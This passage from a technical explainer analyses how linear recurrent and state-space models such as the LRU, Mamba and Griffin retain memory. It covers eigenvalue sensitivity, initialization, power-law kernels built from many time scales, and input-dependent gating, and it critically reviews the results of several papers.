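Under a constant input of 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ). Its derivative with respect to λ is 1/(1 − λ)², which is one million at λ = 0.999. Raising λ from 0.999 to 0.9991 moves the settled state from 1,000 to 1,111, while the same increase at λ = 0.9 moves it from 10 to 10.01.

The LRU reduces the sensitivity in two ways. Input normalization shrinks the state and its derivative by the same factor. Learning ν instead of λ then helps further, because near the unit circle a given change in ν produces a much smaller change in λ. These are the typical sizes under white noise, treating the normalization factor as fixed:

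| Magnitude of λ | State | Sensitivity to λ | Sensitivity to λ, normalized input | Sensitivity to ν, normalized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 500 | 71 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | 707 | 0.71 |
| 0.9999 | 71 | 500,000 | 7,070 | 0.71 |

Together, the two changes almost completely remove the problem for white noise, but not for a constant input, where the sensitivity to ν is about 45 at λ = 0.999 and 141 at λ = 0.9999. It keeps growing as the memory gets longer. The changes therefore help least when a non-rotating mode accumulates a steady signal, as an integrator does.

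Zucchet and Orvieto checked the theory in untrained four-block networks for next-token prediction. As they moved the decay factors towards the unit circle, the gradients of a plain complex diagonal recurrence exploded, and those of its recurrent parameters grew fastest. In the LRU, only the gradients of the phases exploded. The gradients of the gated recurrent unit, an older nonlinear design, all stayed steady because its gates scale the input and the decay in a similar way.

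### Why separate modes are easier to train

Diagonalizing the matrix raised accuracy by 14 points before Orvieto and colleagues had added either remedy, so none of this explains that gain. Zucchet and Orvieto studied diagonalization in a much simpler setting, where one linear recurrence learns to imitate another. The teacher was a random recurrence with 10 state components and decay factors of magnitude around 0.99. The students had 64 components and trained on sequences of 300 steps.

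As the teacher's memory grew, a student with a full matrix did increasingly worse than an LRU, even though the LRU had only about a tenth as many parameters. The researchers then turned one design into the other step by step. Most of the improvement came from restricting the matrix to separate 2 × 2 blocks, each of which can represent one rotating mode. This restriction makes the student slightly less expressive, so the benefit must come from easier training.

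To see why, they measured the curvature of the error around the solution, which determines how large a training step can safely be. In small networks with four hidden components, the full and diagonal recurrences had nearly the same range of curvatures, including some extremely steep directions. A steep direction involved only a few parameters in the diagonal recurrence but many entries in the full matrix, because each entry of that matrix affects all the eigenvalues.

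That difference affects training because Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, adapts the step size of each parameter separately. Diagonalizing the recurrence concentrates the sensitivity in a few parameters without removing it, so Adam can take small steps in those and larger steps in the rest. With a full matrix, Adam has to take small steps in almost every parameter.

The separation weakens when a layer has many modes or when their decay factors are close together, because similar modes can partly substitute for one another. Learning ν instead of λ then matters more. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest this is one reason it helped more in the original LRU experiments than in their own.

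### Why the phase is hard to learn

The same trick does not work for the phase θ. A small change in θ moves λ by |λ| times that change, which is almost the full change near the unit circle. So the normalized sensitivity to θ at |λ| = 0.999 is still about 700, a thousand times the sensitivity to ν. S4 has the same problem. Its step size controls both magnitude and phase, and Zucchet and Orvieto found that the steep curvature moved to the step size.

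Scaling θ by 1 − |λ|² would make it less sensitive and widen the narrow minimum around the correct phase, but it would also flatten the error further away, where it is already almost flat. If a normalized student mode has the right magnitude, 0.99, but the wrong phase, its error under white noise reaches half its maximum when the phase is off by only 0.02 radians, or about one degree. At a magnitude of 0.999, a tenth of that is enough. With larger phase differences the error barely changes, because the student and target modes go out of phase long before they decay. Training therefore has to find a very narrow minimum with little gradient to guide it there.

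Zucchet and Orvieto tried this with a target of magnitude 0.99 and phase π/100, starting from a phase of π/4. When they left the phase unscaled, the error was very steep along the phase direction, but Adam compensated. With the scaling that was theoretically best near the solution, training got stuck in a nearby valley. The LRU learns the logarithm of the phase θ, which gives finer control only when θ is already small.

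These results fit what happened on Path-X. If training can hardly move the phases over long distances, modes that start as fast rotators are unlikely to become integrators, and the designer has to initialize the eigenvalues near the positive real axis. Zucchet and Orvieto also think this difficulty may explain why complex decay factors were of little use in most later models, including Mamba.

### Random matrices that explode

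The LRU's starting values came from the circular law, which Orvieto and colleagues took to mean that a Glorot matrix is approximately stable. Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* that approximate stability is inadequate for long sequences. The law describes where most of the eigenvalues lie, but a single eigenvalue outside the unit circle is enough to make the state explode.

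The largest eigenvalue magnitude approaches 1 as the matrix grows, but typically from above, with an excess of order 1/√n. For a real matrix with n = 500, their approximation gives an average of about 1.016, which multiplies a state by several million over 1,000 steps. In the limit of large n, at least 39% of real Glorot matrices and 63% of complex ones have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle.

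Bar and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the growth for complex matrices:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert W^k x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} \ge \frac{1}{k+1}\prod_{d=1}^{k}\left(1+\frac{d}{n}\right) \approx \frac{e^{k^2/2n}}{k+1} ,$$

where W is the matrix, x is a random input and the approximation requires k to be much smaller than n. If n goes to infinity while k stays fixed, the product tends to 1 and the danger disappears from view. The exponential starts to matter once k is comparable to √n. With n = 500, the bound is already about 130 after 100 steps.

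To fix this, they divide the matrix by a number slightly above 1, chosen so that all the eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle with a probability of about 86%. In their experiments, networks with plain Glorot matrices failed to train on any of the three tasks, while the rescaled version reached 81.5% on sequential CIFAR, 87.6% on film reviews and 47.5% on ListOps. A cruder fix, halving the variance, did worse on images (76.4%) but slightly better on reviews (88.7%). It lowers the largest eigenvalue magnitude to about 0.71, a time constant of less than three steps, so the result on reviews is more evidence that review classification does not need slow modes at initialization.

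These failures conflict with the earlier study, in which a Glorot matrix reached 72.2% on sequential CIFAR and 50.4% on ListOps. Bar and colleagues used image sequences three times as long, about 3,000 steps, which could explain the difference on CIFAR. Both groups used the standard ListOps benchmark, with about 2,000 steps, so some other detail of the setup must explain the difference there. The LRU itself avoids these failures because it draws its decay factors from inside the unit circle and keeps them there.

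### Limiting what a layer can amplify

Keeping every decay factor inside the unit circle guarantees that the state fades when the input stops, but it does not limit how much a layer amplifies its input while the input lasts. Engineers who use such a model to control a machine usually need that limit too. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) introduces a recurrence that provides it.

They measure a sequence by the square root of the sum of its squared values, and define the gain of a system as the largest possible ratio of output to input on this measure. For a single mode with real λ between 0 and 1, input weight b and readout weight c, the gain is

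$$\frac{|cb|}{1-\lambda} .$$

At λ = 0.999 and cb = 1, the gain is 1,000, and for a perfect integrator it is infinite. A gain limit of 1 would require |cb| to be at most 0.001 at λ = 0.999. Such a mode can still retain input for 1,000 steps, but it contributes at most an average of the input to the output, not a sum.

L2RU's formulas turn any choice of the trainable numbers into matrices A, B, C and D that satisfy the limit (D passes the current input straight to the output), so ordinary gradient-based training works without constraints. For square systems, where the input, state and output all have the same size, the formulas can produce almost every linear recurrence within the limit.

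Massai and colleagues also wanted the model to start with a long memory. With simple starting values for the other parameters, and in the limit where a small stabilizing term vanishes, all eigenvalues have the same magnitude,

$$|\lambda| = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{3-\sigma}} ,$$

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that a single parameter controls. A magnitude of 0.999 requires σ ≈ 0.9987. A separate orthogonal matrix sets the phases, and if it is the identity matrix, every mode starts as a leaky integrator. The LRU's ring gives a range of memory lengths, while this start gives every mode the same one.

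The guarantee takes extra computation. The exact version finds the largest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix, and the computation time grows as n³, whereas the LRU keeps its decay factors below 1 with one exponential formula per mode. Massai and colleagues report better accuracy and more stable training than existing state-space models on a benchmark for modelling physical systems, but they say the LRU's diagonal form may be the better choice when no explicit limit is needed.

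## Why models need many time scales and not one integrator

A single mode with λ = 0.999 retains its input for about a thousand steps, but it gives old and recent inputs almost the same weight. In many kinds of data, the newest inputs matter most, and older ones matter less with age but never become quite irrelevant. A common model of this is a power law, in which the influence of an input k steps back falls as k^(−α). Cao cites several studies that found correlations of roughly this form in text.

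### Four modes that imitate a power law

Under a power law that weights the kth most recent input by 1/k, the newest ten of the last 1,000 inputs get 39% of the total weight. Under a mode with λ = 0.999, they get 1.6%. A mode with λ = 0.9 favours the newest inputs, but it retains almost nothing of an input after 100 steps.

A sum of modes does much better. Give four modes the time constants 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and make the product of each mode's input and readout weights 2.303 divided by its time constant:

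$$K_k = 2.303\left(e^{-k} + \tfrac{1}{10}e^{-k/10} + \tfrac{1}{100}e^{-k/100} + \tfrac{1}{1000}e^{-k/1000}\right)$$

| Steps back | Power law 1/k | Four modes | One mode, λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0106 | 0.905 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0029 | 0.741 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00085 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00005 |

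The four modes stay within 23% of the power law between 1 and 1,000 steps. The approximation fails beyond the slowest time constant, and a fifth mode with a time constant of 10,000 would extend its range by another factor of ten.

The weights come from an exact identity:

$$k^{-\alpha} = \frac{1}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\int_0^\infty s^{\alpha-1}e^{-ks}\,ds ,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only sets the scale. A power law is thus a blend of exponentials with every possible decay rate s, all with positive weights. To approximate the integral with a few modes, one can pick rates at even steps on a logarithmic scale. The steps in the example are factors of ten, and 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.

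### How many modes an accurate forecast needs

The response of the four modes ripples around the power law by about 11% because their time constants are far apart. Two modes per factor of ten would cut the ripple to about 0.2%. A more accurate model also has to reach further back in time, which requires a wider range of time constants. The number of modes needed per factor of ten and the number of factors of ten to cover both grow with the logarithm of the accuracy, so the total number of modes grows with the square of that logarithm.

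Yuheng Song proves in *The Cost of Long Memory* that no linear recurrence can improve on this rate. The task is to forecast the next value of a series when the best forecast gives the value from j steps back the weight c·j^(−α), with α above 1. The error is the extra mean squared error compared with that best forecast. For the best linear recurrence with r state components,

$$c_1 e^{-C_1\sqrt r} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; C_2 e^{-c_2\sqrt r} ,$$

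where the constants depend on the series. Reaching an error ε therefore takes a number of modes proportional to log²(1/ε). Going from an error of 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the logarithm, so it takes roughly four times as many modes.

The upper bound comes from a construction like the one above. The lower bound uses a grid of the kernel's values, with the value for lag i + j − 1 in row i and column j. A kernel from r state components gives a grid of rank at most r, meaning that at most r of its rows are independent. The power law's grid has no such limit, and the error of its best rank-r approximation shrinks no faster than an exponential in √r. This argument also applies to full state-transition matrices, so mixing the modes does not improve the rate. Song extends it to a simple kind of input-dependent decay, for independent Gaussian inputs and a target that is linear in them.

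The theorem describes how hard it is to approach perfection, but not how much the distant past is worth. Song also analyses fractional noise, a standard model of series with long memory, in which d measures the strength of the memory and lies between 0 and 1/2. At d = 0.4, a forecast that ignores the past has about twice the smallest possible error variance. Using the last ten values brings the error variance within 1.6% of the minimum, and using the last 1,000 brings it within 0.016%. Very old inputs therefore hardly help to forecast such a series one step ahead. Text may be different, since a single name from 1,000 tokens back can determine the next word.

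### The curse of memory

A recurrence must move closer to instability to imitate a power law over longer distances. Li and colleagues called this type of difficulty the curse of memory in a 2021 analysis of linear recurrent networks. Zucchet and Orvieto later used the same name for the sensitivity of the state to λ. Wang, Li and Li obtained related limits for nonlinear recurrent networks, and Wang and Xue showed that stacked state-space models also forget exponentially.

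In *StableSSM* (2023), Wang and Li prove that if a model's approximation of a target survives small changes to the model's parameters, the target must have exponentially fading memory. For targets whose memory fades more slowly, the eigenvalues have to move towards the stability boundary, where a small change can make the model unstable. To prevent this, they learn the eigenvalues through a formula that keeps them stable, as the LRU does.

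Song turns the problem into a requirement on forecasts. Suppose that each step of a recurrence, linear or not, shrinks the distance between any two states at least by a factor ρ below 1, and that there are fixed limits on how strongly the input affects the state and the state affects the output. The linear influence of an input from j steps back is then at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). To forecast a power law with error ε, the model must satisfy

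$$-\ln\rho \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^{1/(2\alpha-1)}\,\ln\frac{e}{\varepsilon} .$$

The longest time constant that ρ allows is 1/(−ln ρ). If α = 1.5, lowering the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the shortest time constant that meets the condition by about 5.5. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a single mode with λ = 0.9999 can meet it and still have a response of the wrong shape.

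In one experiment, Song kept the decay factors of a diagonal model below a fixed ρ and trained it on three targets. The model left only 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target faded exponentially at the rate ρ, against 1.1% for a power law. For an exponential that faded more slowly than ρ allowed, it left 4.5%, and adding modes did not help. So the shape of a power law is not the main obstacle here. The model fails because part of the target outlasts every mode it is allowed to have. (The earlier results measure error in other ways, mostly over worst-case inputs, so Song does not claim to improve on them in their own terms.)

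### Spacing the time constants

If a layer can afford only a few dozen modes, their placement matters. Cao measures how far two modes duplicate each other by the overlap of their responses, which for decay rates p and q is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{pq}}{p+q} .$$

The overlap between two modes depends only on the ratio of their time constants. It is 1 for identical modes, 0.94 if one time constant is twice the other, and 0.57 if it is ten times the other. This suggests spacing the time constants by a constant factor, as in the four-mode example.

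Cao derives this geometric spacing from three assumptions about the data. Averaging the sequence over blocks of tokens changes the size of its correlations but not their shape, which makes them a power law with an exponent between 0 and 1. No dependency is shorter than one token. And each doubling of the context adds about the same amount of information about the next token. For N modes that have to cover distances from 1 to T, geometric spacing then gives an error of at most

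$$C_5\exp\left(-\frac{\pi^2 N}{\ln T + C_6}\right) .$$

This falls faster in N than Song's bound because T is fixed. If T must grow with the accuracy, so that ln T is proportional to √N, the two rates agree.

Other placements do worse in the analysis. If N rates are drawn at random, the smallest gap between neighbours shrinks as 1/N², so some modes are nearly identical, while the largest gap is of order (ln N)/N and leaves part of the range uncovered. Evenly spaced rates, as in S4D-Real, avoid the near copies but put too few modes at the slow end. Their bound contains N/√T instead of N/ln T, and at T = 2,048, √T is about 45 while ln T is about 7.6.

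Some of these results are less secure than they look. The bound for random rates is worse than the geometric one only if N is large compared with T, but Cao's language models have only 24 or 32 heads per layer and a training length of 2,048. The proofs also use the same symbol for a decay rate and its logarithm, although spacing the rates evenly is different from spacing their logarithms evenly. Cao allows the information per doubling to vary, but if it varies by 20% either way, the guarantee permits errors of 50% in the exponents of the method described below.

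The target kernel is also open to question. Cao gives it the same exponent as the correlations in the data, but the weights of the best forecast generally decay faster than the correlations do. For fractional noise with d = 0.4, Song's formulas give correlations that fall as k^(−0.2) and best-forecast weights that fall as k^(−1.4). Geometrically spaced time scales suit both kernels, but the slow modes need much less weight for the forecast kernel.

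### Changing the spectrum in language models

Cao's method, position-adaptive spectral tapering (PoST), has two parts. The first learns the gaps between the logarithms of neighbouring rates and keeps every gap positive, so the modes stay in order throughout training and start with geometric spacing. The second stretches the spectrum as the sequence grows. A spectrum built for 2,048 tokens has only about 60% of its time constants within the first 100 tokens, so the rest are of little use early on. PoST therefore sets the time constants at position t to

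$$\tau_k(t) = t^{\,(N-k)/(N-1)} , \qquad k = 1,\dots,N .$$

The fastest mode always has a time constant of one step, and the slowest has one equal to the number of tokens so far. The original HiPPO rule similarly lengthened its memory as the sequence grew.

Cao describes the slowest mode's response as exponential in the fraction of the sequence that has passed since an input. This holds only for fairly recent inputs, because the mode decays faster earlier in the sequence. The decay factor at each step t is e^(−1/t), and multiplying these factors gives a power law in which an input's weight is close to its position divided by the current position. At position 1,000, an input from position 10 therefore retains about 1% of its size, whereas Cao's formula gives 37%.

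Cao trained Mamba-2 models with 180 million parameters on 4 billion tokens of web text, and models with 440 million parameters on 9 billion. Mamba-2 divides each layer into heads, each with one learned rate A that the model multiplies by a step size Δ computed from the token. In the ordinary models, the values of A clustered together in every layer, and Cao concludes that most heads had collapsed to similar, fast time scales. The values of A covered a wide range in the models that used PoST.

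However, the plots show only A, and the decay factor, e^(AΔ), also depends on the step size Δ. Two heads with the same A can have very different memory lengths if their step sizes differ, so clumping in A does not establish that the time constants clump. The order in the PoST models is not evidence of what training produces either, because the method enforces it.

The table gives Cao's results, in percent, before and after the change. The first column averages scores on seven standard language benchmarks. The second averages scores on tests in which the model must retrieve one or more sentences hidden in 1,024 to 4,096 tokens of distracting text.

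| Model | Language benchmarks | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180M | 38.7 → 38.8 | 6.3 → 18.8 |
| Mamba-2, 440M | 42.2 → 42.5 | 24.4 → 28.0 |
| RWKV-7, 180M | 39.8 → 40.6 | 25.5 → 25.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180M | 39.1 → 39.8 | 28.9 → 29.8 |

The benchmark gains are very small, and only Mamba-2 gained much in retrieval. In the larger Mamba-2, most of the improvement came at lengths used in training. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, five of its six retrieval scores fell, and the score on the easiest task dropped from 30.4% to 16.2%, even though the method is meant to adapt the memory to longer sequences.

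Small two-layer models gave clearer results on a synthetic task of reading key-value pairs and then returning the value for each key. Cao trained them on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. With the smallest state, average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 61.0% for Mamba-2 and from 63.0% to 72.2% for RWKV-7. RetNet, an older design with one fixed decay factor per head, gained the most, rising from 28.6% to 64.0%. It has no other way to adjust its memory, so a better spectrum should help it most.

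None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the spacing. In Mamba-2, PoST changed the starting rates, forced them to stay in order and made them depend on position. It also replaced random starting step sizes with a fixed value of 0.05. Any of these changes could have produced the gains.

### Repeated modes

A recurrence whose matrix has no diagonal form can remember for longer without an eigenvalue closer to 1. Such a matrix contains a Jordan block, a chain of components that share a decay factor and feed one into the next. Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, proves that a dominant block of size m with decay factor ρ gives a memory of order

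$$k^{m-1}\rho^k .$$

The extra factor comes from the number of ways to distribute the m − 1 handovers between components over k steps, and the exponential decay eventually outweighs it. At ρ = 0.99, a single mode falls to 1% of its peak after about 460 steps. A block of two takes about 760 steps and a block of three about 970, although all three have a time constant of 99.5.

This longer memory makes the state large. At ρ = 0.99, the response to a single input of 1 peaks at about 37 for a block of two, 2,700 for a block of three and 225,000 for a block of four. *Joint Learning of Linear Time-Invariant Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes growth that is polynomial in time and exponential in the size of the block, even in stable systems. Dadwal reports that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, suppresses this growth and preserves the longer memory. In Dadwal's experiments,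 Jordan blocks substantially improved associative recall but made models worse at counting tasks that need several independent totals. A plausible reason is that the components of a block are not independent.

Diagonalizable matrices are dense among all square matrices, as *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) notes, so a diagonal model can come as close to a Jordan block as one likes. For a block of two, it can use

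$$\frac{\lambda_1^k-\lambda_2^k}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2} \approx k\lambda^{k-1}$$

with two nearly equal decay factors. At 0.99 and 0.9899, this is accurate to 0.5% after 100 steps, but the two modes need weights of 10,000 and −10,000 that nearly cancel. An error of 0.1% in one of them changes the response at that point by about 10%. The copies that Cao's spacing rule treats as waste are exactly what this construction needs.

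A Jordan block does not replace a spread of time constants. The response of its last component starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, so it weights inputs of a particular age most heavily. Song's lower bound covers full matrices, so Jordan blocks cannot improve the rate at which a model approaches a power law.

### A spread of time scales and a lone slow mode

Another remedy for clumped decay factors is polarization, which Das and Zhu describe in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*. It fixes one channel as a perfect long-term memory and another as a purely short-term one, then lets training set the other decay factors instead of spacing them carefully. This guarantees an integrator but doesn't guarantee that the other channels cover the time scales in between.

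If a layer has one time constant of 1,000 steps and none of the others is above 10, then after 50 steps without input the slow mode retains 95% of its state and the others less than 1%. The layer then holds only one number from the earlier inputs, their slowly decaying sum. A large input long ago and a smaller, more recent one can leave the same value.

In the four-mode layer, the mode with a time constant of 100 still retains 61% at that point. The layer therefore holds two differently weighted sums of past inputs, and if there was only one input, their ratio gives its age. The slowest mode in this layer supplies only 0.2% of the response to an input one step back, 20% at 100 steps and nearly all of it at 1,000. A time constant of 1,000 in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that the model relies on an integrator, because that also depends on how far away the next time constants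 are.

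## Input-dependent decay in Mamba-style models

In S4 and the LRU, a mode multiplies its state by the same factor at every token. Whether the mode is slow or fast, it therefore forgets filler and relevant tokens at the same rate. A selective model instead computes the factor from the current token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) illustrates the need for this with selective copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce a few tokens scattered at random among filler. A fixed kernel can copy tokens from a constant distance back, but here the distances vary. An S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy, which rose to 97.0% when Gu and Dao made the layer's step size and weights depend on the token.

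### One update, step by step

Mamba treats each feature of its input as a separate channel with its own small state. At token t, a channel first computes a number zₜ, which is a linear function of all the token's features plus a learned constant. The step size is

$$\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{z_t}) .$$

This function, the softplus, is always positive. It is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z itself when z is large. The step size then goes into the zero-order hold formula from S4D:

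$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta_t a}-1}{a}\,b_t\,x_t .$$

The input weight bₜ and the readout weight cₜ are also linear functions of the token. Only the rate a, a negative number, is the same for every token after training. Gu and Dao saw no need to vary it, because it affects the decay only through the product Δₜa.

So a single number sets both how much of the old state the mode loses and how strongly the token enters. In language models of about 350 million parameters, making only Δ depend on the token lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 10.93 to 9.81. Making only b depend on the token gave 10.15, making only c depend on it gave 9.98, and making all three depend on it gave 8.71.

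### Hold or overwrite

The simplest case has one state component per channel, with a = −1 and b = 1. The decay factor is then

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_t}} = 1-\sigma(z_t) ,$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor on the input is 1 − e^(−Δₜ), which equals σ(zₜ). With gₜ = σ(zₜ), the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t .$$

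Older recurrent networks such as the gated recurrent unit use gates of the same form. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input, with weights 1 − g and g. The mode therefore keeps nearly all of its state when g is near 0 and replaces nearly all of it with the input when g is near 1. Because the weights sum to 1, the mode can't keep its whole state and also add the input at full strength. The state never leaves the range of the inputs so far, so ten inputs of 1 can bring it to 1 at most.

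Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 departs from the published formula by multiplying the input by Δₜ alone. With a = −1, the mode still keeps a share 1 − g of its state, but the code multiplies the input by −ln(1 − g) instead of g. The two factors are nearly equal when g is small. At g = 0.99 the code's factor is 4.6, so the state can go outside the range of its inputs, although the tokens whose inputs get the most weight still erase the most of the previous state.

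### What accumulation needs

A mode needs a slower decay rate to add input at nearly full strength without losing its state. At Δ = 1, a mode with a = −1 keeps 37% of its state at each step, while a mode with a = −0.001 keeps 99.9% and multiplies the input by 0.9995. Slowing the rate works because the decay depends on the product Δa, while the input is multiplied by approximately Δ when Δa is close to zero.

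The table gives the factor on the input that goes with each level of retention, for b = 1.

| Share of the state kept | Formula, a = −1 | Released code, a = −1 | Formula, a = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 100 |
| 37% | 0.63 | 1.0 | 632 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 990 |

A slow mode accumulates input well, but the last column shows that it is bad at forgetting on demand. To lose 63% of its state in one step, it needs Δ = 1,000, which also adds the current input with a weight of 632 unless b is close to zero at that token.

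In this example, a model reads a text of ten tokens and should count the pieces of evidence, starting again at a reset token. The input is 1 for evidence and filler and 0 for the reset token. In the first two columns of states, the step size Δ is 1 for evidence, 0.01 for filler and 5 for the reset. In the last column, Δ is 100 times smaller for evidence and filler but still 5 for the reset, and the readout multiplies the state by 100.

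| Token | a = −1 | a = −0.001 | a = −1, small steps, × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Filler | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 3. Evidence | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 4. Filler | 0.87 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 5. Evidence | 0.95 | 3.02 | 2.97 |
| 6. Filler | 0.95 | 3.03 | 2.98 |
| 7. Reset | 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.02 |
| 8. Evidence | 0.63 | 4.01 | 1.01 |
| 9. Filler | 0.64 | 4.02 | 1.02 |
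| 10. Evidence | 0.87 | 5.01 | 2.01 |

The first mode resets but hardly counts the evidence, since its state after three pieces is only slightly higher than after two. The second counts well but barely responds to the reset. The third does both, even though it has the same rate as the first. Each piece of evidence moves its state by only about 0.01, which the readout weight scales up.

A gated mode can therefore accumulate evidence if it writes weakly and the readout amplifies the result, but only over a limited range. After 100 pieces of evidence, the third mode's reading would be 63 instead of 100, while the slow mode's would be 95. Smaller steps would extend the range, but each token would then change the state less, and filler tokens would need even smaller steps to keep their effect negligible.

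### One low factor erases a mode

Between tokens s and t, a mode's retention is the product of the decay factors at the tokens after s. In Mamba this is

$$\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} e^{\Delta_j a} = \exp\Big(a\sum_{j=s+1}^{t}\Delta_j\Big) .$$

How much the state decays depends on the sum of the step sizes Δ, not the number of tokens. Filler tokens with Δ near zero cause very little decay, while one token with a large Δ can cause more than a thousand others combined. If every Δ is equal, the product of the decay factors over k tokens reduces to the usual λᵏ.

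Suppose a mode has a decay factor of 0.999 on 999 tokens and 0.01 on one other token. It retains 0.37% of its state over the 1,000 tokens. Using the median factor, 0.999, for every token would give 37%, and using the mean, 0.998, would give about 14%. A mode can therefore have a decay factor close to 1 on almost every token and still carry almost nothing from one paragraph to the next. Averaging the logarithms of the factors gives the correct total, but doesn't show that most of the loss happened in one step.

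With input-dependent decay, the weight of an old input depends on every token in between and on the input weight b and readout weight c at the two ends, so the kernel is no longer a function of distance alone. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) arranges the retention products in a matrix with one entry for each pair of positions. Multiplying each entry by the dot product of the earlier position's b and the later position's c gives the layer's whole response as a matrix, much like the matrix of scores in attention.

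Selectivity can also extend memory over long distances. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences to recall what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The model still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. For a mode to keep at least half of its state over that distance, the product of Δ and |a| must average below 7 × 10⁻⁷.

### Whether training finds such gates

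The ten-token example assumes suitable step sizes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can learn a selective gate in a simplified model with one gated recurrence followed by a small network. In one of the paper's settings, two relevant patterns appear among filler tokens, and the label depends on which pattern occurs more often. Training aligns the gate with these patterns, while its response to filler stays negligible. Halving the difference between the two patterns' shares quadruples the bounds on the number of examples and training steps.

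In the other setting, each pattern occurs twice, and the label depends on which pair is closer together. Training mainly lowers the gate on filler tokens, and the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the distance between the two relevant tokens. This is consistent with the starting point of the proof, where the gate is 1/2 at every token, so each token in between halves what the state carries.

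The proof of the first result shows that the gate learns which tokens to let into the state, but not that the recurrence learns to accumulate their votes. The model averages its outputs over all positions before it classifies the sequence, and this averaging can count the votes outside the state.

### How many modes share a decay

In Mamba-1, each channel has 16 state components, whose rates start at −1, −2, ..., −16. Step sizes start in the same range as S4's, so a channel's slowest component starts with a time constant between 10 and 1,000 steps, and its fastest with one between 0.6 and 62. Unless training moves the rates closer to zero, Mamba-1 can accumulate over long spans only as in the last column of the ten-token example, with small steps and an amplified readout.

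All 16 components of a channel share one Δₜ, so the fraction of its state that one component retains determines the fraction the others retain. If the component with rate −1 retains 90% of its state over some stretch of text, the one with rate −16 retains 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. Different channels can have different step sizes at the same token, so one channel may reset while another keeps its state.

The spread of rates within a channel seems to matter fairly little. When Gu and Dao started all 16 rates at −1/2, perplexity was 8.85, compared with 8.71 for both the usual starting values and random ones. Training could still move the rates apart, so the comparison tests only the starting values.

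Mamba-2 gives a whole head a single decay factor. A head typically has 64 or 128 channels. With 64 channels and 128 state components in each, 8,192 numbers decay by the same factor at each token, so a token cannot erase one without erasing the rest. Sharing the factor lets the layer be computed as a series of matrix products, which graphics processors handle efficiently. Dao and Gu report that the layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba-1's and allows a state at least eight times as large. They describe the loss in expressive power as slight, but Lahoti and colleagues say that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba-1 when both have the same resources for inference.

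Griffin, a language model from Google DeepMind, starts from the LRU instead of S4. De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, define its recurrence, without complex numbers, as

$$\lambda_t = \alpha^{8 r_t}, \qquad h_t = \lambda_t\,h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\, i_t\,x_t .$$

Each mode has a learned number α between 0 and 1. The gates rₜ and iₜ are sigmoid functions of the token and provide separate controls for the decay and the input. When rₜ = 0, the mode keeps its state unchanged and the input factor is zero. When rₜ = 1, the decay factor is α⁸, the lowest value any token can produce.

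De and colleagues initialize α⁸, not α, at values spread evenly between 0.9 and 0.999. The time constants run from 9.5 to 1,000 steps at r = 1 and are twice as long at r = 0.5. With these values, no single token can remove more than 10% of a mode's state. De and colleagues contrast their mechanism, which can ignore a token and preserve the past, with Mamba's, which can reset the state. Training can lower α until a reset becomes possible. At α = 0.5, r = 1 keeps only 0.4% of the state, but r must fall to about 0.0002 to keep 99.9%.

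The square root is the LRU's input normalization, recomputed at every token. At λ = 0.999 it multiplies the input by 0.045, compared with 0.001 for Mamba's gate with a = −1. Griffin's modes therefore lie between an average and a sum, as the LRU's do. The factor iₜ can only reduce the input further.

Griffin and most large models with Mamba-style layers combine recurrence with attention. Griffin, which De and colleagues scaled to 14 billion parameters, follows every two recurrent blocks with a block of attention over the last 1,024 tokens. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent's Hunyuan team and Moonshot AI's Kimi team, which combine attention with layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They expect linear layers to appear mainly in such hybrids, because a fixed-size state is poor at looking up exact details. When they tested 1.5-billion-parameter models on extracting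 facts from web pages, a pure Mamba-3 scored 28.5%, a transformer 48.9% and a hybrid of the two 58.5%. In a hybrid, attention can look up a name from much earlier in the text, so the slow modes do not have to store it.

### Why language models dropped complex factors

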